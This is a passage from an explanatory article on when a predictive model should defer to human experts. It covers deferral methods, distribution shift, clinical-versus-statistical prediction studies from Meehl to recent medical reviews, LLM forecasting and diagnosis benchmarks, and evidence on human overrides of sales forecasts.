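*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) discusses methods that leave the model unchanged and learn to recognize cases where the expert is right and the model is wrong. Those cases are also scarce. If the model and a doctor are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the doctor is right and the model wrong for 9% of patients, or about three in a series of 30.

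Some recent methods need fewer expert answers. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) presents a method that predicts an expert's mistakes from as few as 20 labelled examples. But the paper uses simulated experts, and the method still learns from a large set of images with known true labels. It is therefore much more useful when a hospital recruits a new doctor than when it faces a new disease.

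Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) go further in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, with a system that keeps learning as it handles cases. After each case, the system receives feedback only on whether the answer it used was right. The mix of cases and the experts' reliability can change over time, but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed. They write that deferral would be ill-posed without a consistent source of truth, because nobody could assess the experts. Mou and colleagues also allow for experts who tire during the day, but assume that the task stays the same.

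### Cases that look the same to the model

Before a hospital tries to learn a full deferral rule, it can test whether its doctors have information that the model lacks. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) consider two patients with identical X-rays, only one of whom has a collapsed lung. A doctor who can tell such patients apart more often than chance must know something that the image doesn't show.

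Identical X-rays hardly ever occur, so they work with groups of patients who look alike to the available models. They call a group S indistinguishable if, for every model f in some chosen class,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Here X is the input, Y the outcome and α a small tolerance. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, so the condition means that no model in the class is much use for predicting who in the group is ill. The test computes the same covariance for the expert's predictions. If it is clearly different from zero, the expert is adding information that the models lack.

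Suppose half of a group is ill, and a doctor calls half of it ill and classifies 70% of the patients correctly. The covariance between the doctor's calls and the actual illness is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10. Alur and colleagues prove that a simple regression on the expert's predictions then has a lower mean squared error than every model in the class, by at least four times the squared covariance minus an allowance of 2α. In this example the gain is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, which lowers the error from 0.25, the best a model can do if it can't tell these patients apart, to 0.21.

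They also give a threshold for models with yes-or-no predictions. If such models could fully account for what the expert knows, the covariance would be at most √(α/2) in every group, which is 0.05 when α is 0.005. The conclusion always depends on the class of models. An expert may pass the test because she has examined the patient, or because the models are too simple to find a pattern in the data, in which case a better model would do as well as she does.

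Alur and colleagues applied the idea to eight leading algorithms from a public competition and 500 chest X-rays. They took the majority vote of five radiologists as the truth and used three other radiologists as the experts. In diagnosing atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, the experts did no better than the algorithms overall. But all eight algorithms diagnosed atelectasis in the same 148 patients, 29.6% of the sample. Among these patients, each expert's answers correlated with the truth better than any algorithm's.

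This doesn't mean that the hospital should have handed those patients to a radiologist. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 had the condition and 42 did not, which makes it possible to count the correct answers:

| Who decides | Right about the 106 with the condition | Right about the 42 without it | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the algorithms | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
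| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

If all mistakes count the same, deferring to a radiologist gets one more patient right at best and nine fewer at worst. A radiologist's reading can still improve the prediction a good deal, even if it shouldn't replace the model's. Of the 113 patients whom the first radiologist called positive, 79% had the condition, compared with 49% of the 35 others. Using those two percentages as forecasts lowers the Brier score in this group from 0.203 to 0.187.

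This evidence is weaker because radiologists also decided which answers counted as correct, so some of the agreement may come from habits the profession shares. On the other hand, these radiologists saw only the X-ray, and a doctor who had also examined the patient might have added more. A second experiment avoids the first problem because its outcomes were matters of fact. People looked at photographs of teams that had attempted an escape room and predicted which teams had succeeded. The best group of people was right 67.3% of the time and a fitted model 72.2%. Yet among teams to which the model gave similar chances, people's guesses still helped predict which had escaped.

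### Weighing a second forecast instead of switching to it

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) shows how much a second forecast can add to an existing one. The existing forecasts in the paper come from prediction markets, forecasting crowds and statistical models, and the second forecasts come from language models, but the same algebra applies when a doctor adds a forecast to a model's.

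Let g be the existing forecast, f the second one and y the outcome, coded 0 or 1. Write d = f − g for the disagreement and e = g − y for the error of the existing forecast. Moving a fraction λ of the way from g towards f changes the error from e to e + λd, so the expected squared error is

E[e²] + 2λE[de] + λ²E[d²]

This is a parabola in λ, and its lowest point gives

best weight = −E[de] / E[d²]

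gain = E[de]² / E[d²]

Whether blending in the second forecast helps depends on E[de], which is negative when the second forecast tends to be lower than the first where the first is too high, and higher where it is too low. If E[de] = −0.01 and E[d²] = 0.04, the best weight on the second forecast is 0.25, which lowers the Brier score by 0.0001/0.04 = 0.0025. With that weight, a market forecast of a 70% chance of an interest-rate cut and a language model's forecast of 55% give a blend of 66.25%.

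Deferring means giving the second source a weight of 1. With these numbers, it would raise the Brier score by 2 × (−0.01) + 0.04 = 0.02, making the predictions clearly worse. In general, deferring beats keeping the first source only if the best weight is above one half. Blending can help under the much weaker condition that the best weight is not zero, provided that somebody knows that weight.

Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 questions with known answers, using four open-weight language models that made their forecasts without seeing the existing ones. The best of the four had a Brier score of 0.0946, a quarter worse than the recalibrated existing forecasts, which scored 0.0757. Blending in the language models' forecasts still lowered the score to 0.0732, a 3.35% improvement (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). Recalibrating the existing forecasts by the same method, but without the language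 models, lowered the score only to 0.0756, so most of the gain came from the information the models added.

The gain from adding language models depended on the existing forecast. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, it was too small to distinguish from zero. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the market and crowd questions by how many people or how much money they had attracted, the total weight on the language models fell from 0.20 in the lowest quarter to 0.03 in the highest. Showing the language models the existing forecast first made their own forecasts more accurate but roughly halved what they added to a blend. If doctors behave the same way, a hospital that wants a useful second opinion from them should ask for it before showing them the model's score.

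The language models in these results answered questions retrospectively, so they may have learned some of the answers in training, despite a 31-day gap between the end of their training data and each forecast date. They also couldn't search for information, and their training data ended in mid-2024 or earlier. On 1,173 later questions that Tiwari and colleagues had set aside, the gain was similar, but its interval included zero.

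Until 150 questions have resolved, the system returns the existing forecast unchanged. After that, it fits one set of weights shared by all sources and another for each source, then mixes the two. The source's own weights get a share of n/(n + 50), where n is the number of resolved questions from that source. This share is one sixth for a source with ten resolved questions, and a source with none uses only the shared weights.

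Some such caution is necessary because the weight is hard to estimate. In the example above, if the existing forecast typically misses by 0.4, the products of d and e scatter by about 0.08, and a weight fitted to n cases adds roughly 0.16/n to the Brier score through estimation error. With fewer than about 64 cases, this error cancels the whole gain of 0.0025. A hospital with 30 patients on record would do better to leave its model's forecast alone or to choose a modest weight by judgment.

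Blending can also reduce the expert's work, since the expert can judge only part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, had a language model rate about 3,400 conference papers on ten aspects and used human ratings for only some of those aspects. With 20% to 30% of the human ratings, they predicted the final review scores about as well as with all of them. But they treated the human ratings as correct, so their results don't account for expert error.

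### What shift does to the rule

Every number in these rules comes from past cases, including the model's chance of error, the expert's chance of error and the weight for a blend. Suppose a new disease has made the model wrong about 55% of patients like the earlier one with a 70% chance of sepsis, and the doctor wrong about 60%. The hospital's software still compares the old error rates, 0.30 for the model and 0.25 for the doctor, and hands the case to the doctor, although the model is now wrong less often. Chow's shortcut for the error rate fails in the same way because it still gives the old figure.

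A blend also does worse after a shift, though not as badly as an outright switch. If the shift changes E[de] from −0.01 to +0.01 and leaves E[d²] unchanged, the old weight of 0.25 raises the Brier score by 0.0075, three times the reduction it gave before. Switching entirely to the second source would raise the score by 0.06.

A learned deferral rule can go wrong even when the diseases stay the same and only the images deteriorate. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, trained systems to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, and then added noise or blur to the test images. When noise was added, one of the two learned rules consistently handed over images that the model had classified correctly. Even on clean images, this rule had mostly learned to hand over patients with glaucoma, whether or not the model classified them correctly.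 Rules based on the model's uncertainty generally did better. No doctor took part, so the experiment shows how well each system identified the model's mistakes, but not whether a doctor would have corrected them.

Theory gives a limit on how bad a shift can be. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the error of a model that learned from one population and works in another. In the form that Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives, and leaving out a term that shrinks as the old records accumulate, the bound is

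error in the new population ≤ best achievable error in the old one + average gap between the old and new relations + distance between the old and new inputs

The relation here is the true risk for each set of measurements. The distance is the largest difference, across all groups of patients, between a group's share of one population and its share of the other.

The imaginary ward of 1,000 patients shows how the terms change under the two kinds of shift. The model was exactly right on the old records, so the first term is zero. Under covariate shift, the share of patients with fever rose by 40 percentage points, so the distance is 0.4. The gap is zero. The bound therefore allows an average error of up to 0.4 in the predicted risks, although the true error is zero. Under concept shift, the risk fell by 20 percentage points for the one-fifth of patients who had fever. The distance is zero and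 the gap is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is also the true error.

A hospital can estimate the distance from new patients' charts on the day they arrive. In this example, though, the distance gives a false alarm in the first case and misses the real damage in the second. Only the gap detects that damage, and the hospital needs patients' outcomes to estimate the gap.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

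An extreme example shows why a better monitor would not solve this problem. In the old records, half of the patients had a fever, all of those had sepsis, and nobody else did. The model has learned this pattern perfectly. Next month, either nothing changes (world A) or a new disease reverses the pattern (world B), so that everyone without a fever has sepsis and nobody with a fever does. In both worlds, half of the patients have a fever.

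The model is always right in world A and always wrong in world B. But the charts look the same in both, and so does anything calculated from them, including the model's predictions, its confidence and any measure of how unusual a patient is. An alarm based on inputs therefore goes off equally often in both worlds. Replacing the model doesn't solve the problem without new outcomes. Each of the new model's predictions would be right in one world and wrong in the other, so its error rates in the two worlds would add up to 100%.

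Suppose the hospital also has a doctor who relies on signs other than fever and is right 80% of the time in both worlds. If q is the probability of being in world B, the model's expected accuracy is 1 − q, and the hospital should defer to the doctor when q is above 20%. The charts can't supply q, so it has to come from another source, such as a virologist who knows that the new virus causes fever without bacterial infection. She is useful even if she never diagnoses a patient, because she knows which world the hospital is in. A doctor who relies on fever, as the model does, is also wrong in world B, so deferring to her doesn't help.

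Researchers have proved more general versions of this point. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies what a learner must assume when it has outcomes for the old population but only inputs for the new one. Two of these assumptions are that the two populations have similar inputs and that some single classifier would do well in both. World B meets the first perfectly but violates the second, which nobody can check from charts.

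One popular remedy is to transform the data until old and new inputs look alike, then apply a model that works on the old ones. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which the transformed inputs match and the model works on the old data but still fails in the new population. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that inputs without outcomes can replace much of the labelled data under strong assumptions about how the two populations are related. Even then, the number of samples needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows.

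A few confirmed outcomes can reveal a change that would not show up in any number of charts. In the example of the two worlds, the first patient whose diagnosis is confirmed shows which world is the real one. In the milder example, where the risk with fever is either still 30% or has fallen to 10%, the hospital could follow 20 feverish patients and conclude that the risk had dropped if three or fewer had sepsis. It would be wrong 11% of the time if nothing had changed and 13% of the time if the risk had dropped. With 50 patients and a cut-off of nine or fewer, both error rates are at most 4%. A busy ward can collect 50 such outcomes within weeks.

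## Studies that gave experts and formulas the same cases

The doctor's 80% accuracy in the example of the two worlds was an assumption. To find out how accurate real experts are, and whether a formula would do better, researchers have both predict the same cases. In a 1954 book, Meehl summarized 20 such studies and concluded that the formulas predicted better (as recounted in Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*). Later reviewers found well over a hundred such studies.

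Meehl set two conditions for a fair comparison. The expert and the formula must use the same data, because otherwise a difference in accuracy could come from better information or from better use of it. The formula must also be tested on cases that nobody used to build it. If someone fits a regression to 30 patients using nine predictors unrelated to the outcome, it will still explain on average 9/29, or 31%, of the variance in those patients' outcomes, but none of the variance in the next 30 patients' outcomes.

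### The psychologists and the pathologists

The 861 patients in the first row of Dawes's table come from a study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg. Each had filled in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire scored on several scales. Goldberg asked 29 judges to decide from these scores alone whether each patient was neurotic or psychotic, and compared their answers with the actual diagnosis. The judges were right 62% of the time on average, and the best judge was right 67% of the time. A formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time.

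The formula classified about 69 more patients correctly than the average judge and about 26 more than the best judge. The second figure understates the formula's advantage, because Goldberg could identify the best of the 29 judges only after scoring all their answers, and whoever comes first among 29 people has usually had some luck. A clinic choosing a psychologist in advance would do worse than 67% on average.

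In a later paper, Goldberg, in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the same judgments to ask when a formula that imitates a judge will predict better than the judge. The answer comes from an identity called the lens model equation, which Kaufmann and Wittmann use to compare studies:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's answers and the outcomes. Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the available measurements predicts the outcomes. Rₛ is how well a weighted sum reproduces the judge's answers, so it measures consistency. G is the correlation between those two sums, which is high if the judge weights the measurements roughly correctly. C is the correlation between the two sums' errors, so it reflects anything valid that the judge knows or does beyond adding up the measurements.

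If a judge has G = 0.8, Rₑ = 0.6, Rₛ = 0.75 and C = 0, the judge's answers correlate at 0.36 with the outcomes. A formula that applies the judge's own weights consistently has a correlation of G × Rₑ, or 0.48. The judge predicts better than this formula only if C is above about 0.23. Knowledge of broken legs would raise C, so in terms of the equation, Meehl and the defenders of discretion disagree about how large C is.

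C, the correlation between the parts of the judgments and outcomes that linear models don't explain, is usually too small for judges to predict better than linear models of themselves. Kaufmann and Wittmann list 39 tasks from medicine, business, education and psychology that compared judges with such models. The models' predictions correlated more strongly with the outcome than the judges' did in 28 tasks, less strongly in ten, and equally in one. The median gain in correlation was only 0.04. They found no clear evidence that the gain depended on whether the judges were experts or novices.

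Judges beat their models by the most in a study of IQ estimates from the Rorschach inkblot test, where the clinicians' correlations were 0.14 and 0.17 higher than their models'. But five students doing the same task beat their models by 0.19, so the judges' advantage doesn't seem to have come from clinical experience. In another study of IQ estimates from the Rorschach, the models of ten clinical judges beat the judges by 0.05.

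A model of a judge has an unusual advantage when precedents are scarce because it can be built from the judge's answers without any data on outcomes. A hospital could in principle have built one from its doctors' judgments in the first weeks of the pandemic. The model would have made those judgments more consistent, though no better informed.

The psychologist Hillel Einhorn's study of pathologists shows how much that limitation can matter. Three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They rated nine features of each slide and then the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings were almost useless for predicting how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the nine feature ratings did predict survival.

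So the pathologists could see the relevant features but couldn't weigh them correctly. A model of their overall ratings would not have solved this problem, because consistency doesn't improve predictions when G is close to zero. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's table, such a model does no better than the pathologists. Only a formula fitted to actual survival times could find the right weights, and those times were known only after the patients had died. Hodgkin's disease has since become curable in most patients. Einhorn's weights would badly underestimate their survival today, as would a pathologist whose experience ended with those 193 patients.

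### Grove's 136 studies

Grove, Zald, Lebow and colleagues (2000) collected 136 studies from medicine and psychology in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 of them, the clinician was in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 64. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Within these fields, the advantage didn't depend on the judges' experience or the kind of prediction. Kaufmann and Wittmann caution that the result may not carry over to horse races, weather or stock prices.

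Across all 136 studies, having more data than the formula did not help the clinicians, although the broken-leg story suggests that experts win when they know something extra. The clinicians had more data in seven of the eight studies they won, but also in many of the studies they lost or tied. When the data included an interview, they did even worse compared with the formula.

An interview can make predictions worse even if the interviewer learns nothing false. Suppose a test score has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and an interviewer forms an impression of the candidate that is unrelated to either. If the interviewer gives the impression and the score equal weight, the combined prediction's correlation with the outcome falls to 0.5/√2, or 0.35. To ignore the impression, the interviewer would have to know that it is uninformative, and people seldom think so after an hour with someone.

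Grove's finding is evidence that decisive facts outside the formula are not common. If they were, clinicians with access to more facts should have closed the gap. Clinicians may still handle such facts well in the rare cases where they arise, since a few good decisions would be hard to detect among many ordinary ones.

### Doctors do better in medical reviews

Two later reviews, both limited to medicine, report much better results for the experts. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies in which doctors and published models predicted patients' outcomes. The models had a median AUC of 0.73 and the doctors 0.71. Of the 124 usable comparisons of discrimination, 31 significantly favoured the model, 35 significantly favoured the doctors, and 58 showed no significant difference.

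Colunga-Lozano and colleagues found ties in 47% of comparisons, the same proportion as in Grove. In the rest, the doctors won slightly more often than the formulas, but in Grove the formulas won eight times as often as the experts. Colunga-Lozano and colleagues judged 39 of their 41 studies to be at high risk of bias, and their 124 comparisons come from only 29 studies, so the doctors' small lead means little. Only four studies directly compared calibration, and they found that the models were better calibrated.

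The main evidence on diagnosis is *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015), which covers 31 studies of 13 conditions, from sore throats to blood clots in the lung. In 46 comparisons between doctors and prediction rules, the rules missed about as many diagnoses as the doctors in 36, fewer in two and more in eight. No rule both missed a smaller share of diagnoses than the doctors it was compared with and cleared more patients of the disease.

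Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences come from the thresholds experts and formulas use to separate sick patients from healthy ones. Three of their studies of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), all in emergency department patients, illustrate this.

| Patients | Who or what decides | Embolism patients correctly identified | Other patients correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
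| 607 | Doctors | 54% | 76% |
| 607 | Wells score, low risk if under 2 | 79% | 57% |
| 607 | Wells score, low risk if 4 or under | 59% | 78% |
| 2,477 | Doctors | 69% | 72% |
| 2,477 | Wells score, low risk if under 2 | 62% | 75% |
| 2,477 | Charlotte score | 36% | 89% |
| 8,138 | Doctors | 71% | 69% |
| 8,138 | PERC rule | 96% | 25% |

The number of patients the Wells score flags depends on the cut-off. At the higher cut-off, it did slightly better than the doctors on both measures, but only 61 of the 607 patients had an embolism, so the difference in the share caught is about three people. The PERC rule is designed to miss almost no embolisms, and it sends three-quarters of the patients without one for further tests. Whether that is better than the doctors' performance depends on how harmful a missed embolism is compared with an unnecessary scan, which accuracy figures don't measure.

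### Why the reviews disagree

The medical reviews relax Meehl's first condition. A doctor in an emergency department has seen the patient, while most prediction rules use only a few items that staff can add up quickly. If the two tie, the doctor's extra information roughly made up for whatever the doctor lost in combining it, so a tie is weak evidence that doctors combine information as well as a formula does.

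That explanation seems to conflict with Grove's finding that extra data didn't help. Both could be right if the extra data differed in kind. A psychologist learns little about who will reoffend from an unstructured interview, but a doctor can probably learn a good deal about an embolism from a patient's breathing and colour. None of the reviews tested this directly.

Sanders and colleagues also applied Meehl's second condition more strictly. They accepted a rule only if researchers had tested it in a different time, place or setting from the one where it was developed. Distribution shift tends to make formulas less accurate under new conditions, whereas the doctors were working in their own hospitals. A review that includes formulas tested on patients from the original clinic will find them more accurate.

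In 33 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors recorded the patient's details on a structured form before giving their opinion, which may have led them to consider the same items the rule used. In another five, they also had the rule's result, so those comparisons are better evidence about overriding a rule than about unaided judgment.

The choice of score also matters, because the AUC ignores calibration. Many studies in Grove's review counted correct and incorrect decisions, which penalizes a judge for setting the decision threshold too high or too low. The few calibration results in Colunga-Lozano and colleagues suggest that doctors are weakest at calibration. Poor calibration is a serious problem for a deferral rule that compares expected losses, although a hospital with enough past cases can recalibrate the doctors' estimates.

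Of the 31 diagnostic studies, 27 had a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts. The most common problem was that whoever made the final diagnosis may have known the doctor's diagnosis or the rule's result, which could have favoured either. In most of the studies that applied the rule to the data afterwards, Sanders and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the researchers knew the final diagnosis when they did so, and knowing it would probably have helped the rule.

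Doctors also get better feedback on some questions than on others. A scan confirms or rules out an embolism within hours, and the doctor who suspected it usually hears the result, whereas a psychologist who predicts violence may never learn what happened. Kaufmann and Wittmann left out studies that gave judges feedback, arguing that people making real decisions rarely receive any. That is a fair description of parole boards, but less so of emergency departments.

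### Newborns and rare diseases in 2026

A South Korean study nearly meets both of Meehl's conditions. In *Machine-Learning Models Outperform Clinicians in Predicting Postnatal Growth Failure* (2026), Lim, Park and colleagues trained a model on 7,954 babies with very low birth weight to predict which ones would grow too slowly before discharge. They tested it on 100 babies from one hospital, about half of whom did grow too slowly. Nine neonatologists made predictions for the same babies from the same 13 facts about the first week of life. The model correctly predicted the outcome for 79 babies, the median neonatologist for 52, and the best neonatologist for 60.

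The neonatologists' main failing seems to have been too much caution in identifying growth failure. They recognized only 16% of the babies who had it, although they correctly cleared 86% of the others. Their AUC of 0.51 is the average of those two percentages, and the model's 0.79 is the average of its corresponding 82% and 76%. The study therefore compares the neonatologists and the model at a single cut-off and doesn't show how well the neonatologists could have ranked the babies by risk.

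Caution alone doesn't explain the doctors' poor results. They predicted growth failure for 16% of the babies who developed it and 14% of those who didn't, which is hardly better than choosing babies at random. If the scores for both groups follow bell curves, someone who ranked the babies as well as the model did could have caught about 70% of the growth failures with the same false-alarm rate. Nurses did no better than the doctors, and more experienced doctors did no better than junior ones. Lim and colleagues point out that clinicians rarely receive structured feedback on early predictions of growth. The doctors also had only a questionnaire, and might have learned more from seeing the babies.

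Microsoft's study of difficult diagnoses, published in *Science* in October 2026, bears more directly on cases with few precedents. It includes 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are hard. An earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains the procedure. The participant, human or machine, starts each case with limited information, asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full record acts as gatekeeper and reveals only what the participant asks for.

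Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, uses several language-model agents that act as a panel of doctors and debate the diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it diagnosed 83% of the journal cases correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

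In the 2025 version of the comparison, which was less fair, the system scored 85.5% and 21 physicians scored 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians had no textbooks or colleagues to consult, and that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions. The 2026 study showed that the restriction mattered. Physicians without references scored 22%, which was 14 percentage points lower than those with access to textbooks and the internet, who still scored 47 points below the system.

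The study did not test specialists or teams, who would normally take over cases this hard. It therefore shows that a hospital should not transfer a baffling case from this system to a lone generalist, but it does not show how the right specialist would do. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would fare better. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

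Meehl's first condition applies differently here because each participant chooses which data to collect, so the scores reflect skill in asking questions as well as in combining the answers. Microsoft's system also uses language models trained on an enormous amount of text, rather than a formula fitted to data from earlier patients, so it can recognize a disease from published descriptions even if no local record contains an example.

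A disease that is new to a doctor may still have precedents in the published literature. One that affects one person in 100,000 will probably never appear among a family doctor's 2,000 patients, but a country of 300 million people has about 3,000 cases, and some of their doctors will have published reports. The *Science* results suggest that the machine should not defer to a human on rare diseases, at least when the human is a generalist. The results don't extend to diseases that nobody has described, because every case in the benchmark needed an established diagnosis to be scored.

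### What the comparisons leave out

All of these studies need many cases with known outcomes, so they contain few cases of a new kind. Suppose 1,000 patients include ten with a new disease. The doctors diagnose eight of the ten correctly and the formula only two. Among the other 990, the formula is right eight percentage points more often, as in Goldberg's study. Overall, the formula correctly diagnoses about 73 more patients than the doctors do, and the published average doesn't show that the doctors were far better with the new disease.

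Researchers could analyze the unfamiliar patients separately in a larger study. Suppose the doctor is right and the formula wrong for 30% of these patients, and the reverse is true for 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 77 unfamiliar patients. If such patients make up 1% of admissions, the study would have to include about 7,700 people. The largest embolism study in the table was big enough, but neither its aims nor those of the other studies required analyzing unusual patients separately.

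Decisions can also hide the outcomes a comparison needs. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) open *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* with Pennsylvania's parole system, where a board considers many offenders once they have served half their maximum sentence. If the board keeps someone in prison, nobody finds out whether that person would have reoffended on release. A comparison based on released prisoners therefore leaves out everyone the board considered too dangerous. That includes any whose danger it recognized from some unusual fact and any it was wrong to hold, and nobody can tell from the records which group is larger.

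Dawes, Faust and Meehl strongly favored statistical prediction, but they allowed an exception for judgments that rest on well-tested theory. This exception matters in new situations because a theory describes how an outcome comes about, and that description can remain true in circumstances that past data don't cover.

Drug dosing is a simple example. During a steady infusion, the level of a drug in the blood settles at the infusion rate divided by the rate at which the body clears the drug. A patient who receives 10 milligrams an hour and clears 5 litres of blood an hour ends up with 2 milligrams per litre. If the kidneys do four-fifths of the clearing and then fail, clearance drops to 1 litre an hour and the level rises to 10 milligrams per litre. A doctor who knows this can foresee the danger in the first such patient she meets, whereas a regression fitted to people with healthy kidneys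 has no data from which to estimate the effect of kidney failure.

The doctor's advantage in this example comes from an equation, which a computer can apply more reliably than she can. The exception is therefore a reason to use theory instead of past frequencies, but only sometimes a reason to prefer a person's unaided judgment. Someone still has to notice that the kidneys have failed and know that the equation applies, which is close to the virologist's role in the two-worlds example.

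How far to trust an expert's theory depends largely on how well other people have tested it. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were a warning of sudden death, and widely believed that drugs to suppress them would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that patients who took either of two such drugs died more than twice as often as those who took a placebo, even though the drugs suppressed the irregular beats. In the first weeks of a new disease, most of the theories available to an expert are similarly untested.

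## What happens when people override a model

In most of the comparisons so far, the expert made predictions without seeing the formula's answer. If the broken-leg argument is right, an expert who can see that answer should do better than either alone, because she can accept it for ordinary patients and change it only when she knows something decisive.

Goldberg tested this in a follow-up to his study of neurotic and psychotic patients. He gave judges the formula's answer for each patient, told them how accurate the formula was, and let them use the answer as they wished. The judges became slightly more accurate, but each would have done better by always following the formula.

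Leli and Filskov (1984) got a similar result with clinicians who looked for signs of brain damage in intelligence-test results. A decision rule classified 83% of new cases correctly. Inexperienced clinicians were right 63% of the time without the rule and 68% with it, while experienced ones were right 58% of the time without it and 75% with it. The experienced group improved much more with the rule, but would have gained another eight percentage points by always following it.

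Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who can override a formula find too many exceptions to it. They correct some of its errors but replace more of its correct predictions with wrong ones.

### How strong a reason an override needs

The exceptions need not be imaginary for this to happen. When a question has only two possible answers, an override corrects the model if the model was wrong and introduces an error if it was right. It follows that

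change in accuracy = share of cases overridden × (2 × share of overrides that are right − 1)

so overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. Suppose the experienced clinicians overrode the rule in 20% of cases. They finished eight points below it, so 30% of their overrides must have been right. Someone who picked cases at random and reversed the rule's answer would have been right only 17% of the time. On that assumption, the clinicians did know something about where the rule failed, but not enough to justify acting on it.

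Overriding a more accurate model requires a stronger reason. If a rule is right 83% of the time, the odds that it is right are almost 5 to 1, so a clinical sign justifies an override only if it is at least about five times as common among patients the rule gets wrong as among those it gets right. For Goldberg's formula, which was right 70% of the time, a sign 2.3 times as common would be enough. If a new disease cut a model's accuracy to 55%, a sign only 1.2 times as common would be enough. Overrides are therefore easiest to justify when conditions have changed, as long as the sign the doctor relies on still means what it used to.

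### Changes to sales forecasts

Companies can test overrides directly in sales forecasting by keeping both the computer's forecast and the one their staff settled on, then comparing them with actual sales. For *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) collected more than 60,000 such pairs from three manufacturers and a retailer. Staff at the manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of the computer's monthly forecasts, usually in meetings where they discussed promotions, customers and recent sales.

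The table covers the manufacturers. Error is the gap between forecast and sales as a percentage of sales. A change counts as small if it was smaller than the median change in the same direction at that company.

| Change to the computer's forecast | Forecasts | Average error before and after | Median error before and after | Small changes in the right direction | Large changes in the right direction |
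|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 4,013 | 29.1%, then 39.6% | 20.2%, then 17.6% | 55% | 74% |
| Downward | 3,392 | 46.9%, then 26.6% | 20.7%, then 15.7% | 63% | 79% |

Together, the changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. All of that benefit came from the downward changes, since the upward ones increased the average error. If the companies had made only the downward changes, the average error across these 7,405 forecasts would have fallen by about nine points.

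The averages exaggerate the difference, however, because percentage errors can be much larger for forecasts that are too high, which favors downward changes. A forecast of 300 units when sales are 100 has an error of 200%, but a forecast of 100 when sales are 300 has an error of only 67%. Median accuracy, which extreme errors hardly affect, improved after both upward and downward changes. The typical upward change helped a little, and a minority that were far too optimistic caused most of the harm.

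*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) reports that larger changes to forecasts tended to bring larger improvements, while small ones often made the forecasts worse. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) suggests that forecasters make large changes only when they have reliable information, because senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong. Many of the small changes seemed to be made more to show that the forecaster had been working. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, before they get tired.

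Fildes and Goodwin also blame overconfidence. Forecasters could find a story for every movement in a sales graph, including the random ones. Fildes and Goodwin borrow an example from the writer Nassim Taleb. On a day in December 2003 when Saddam Hussein's capture dominated the news, the price of US Treasury bonds rose and then fell half an hour later, and Bloomberg News attributed both movements to the capture.

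Meehl wanted somebody to record how overrides turned out, which might have corrected some of this. In a survey of forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for their changes, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

Some of the forecasters' improvement came from correcting a poor formula. Some companies fitted their statistical methods to only six months of sales. For products whose forecasts the manufacturers left alone, the software had an average error of 60.5%, while repeating the previous month's sales would have had an error of 37.5%. But the forecasts that people lowered also beat that simple rule, by about 15 points on average, so the forecasters must also have known things that recent sales didn't show.

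### Products with little history

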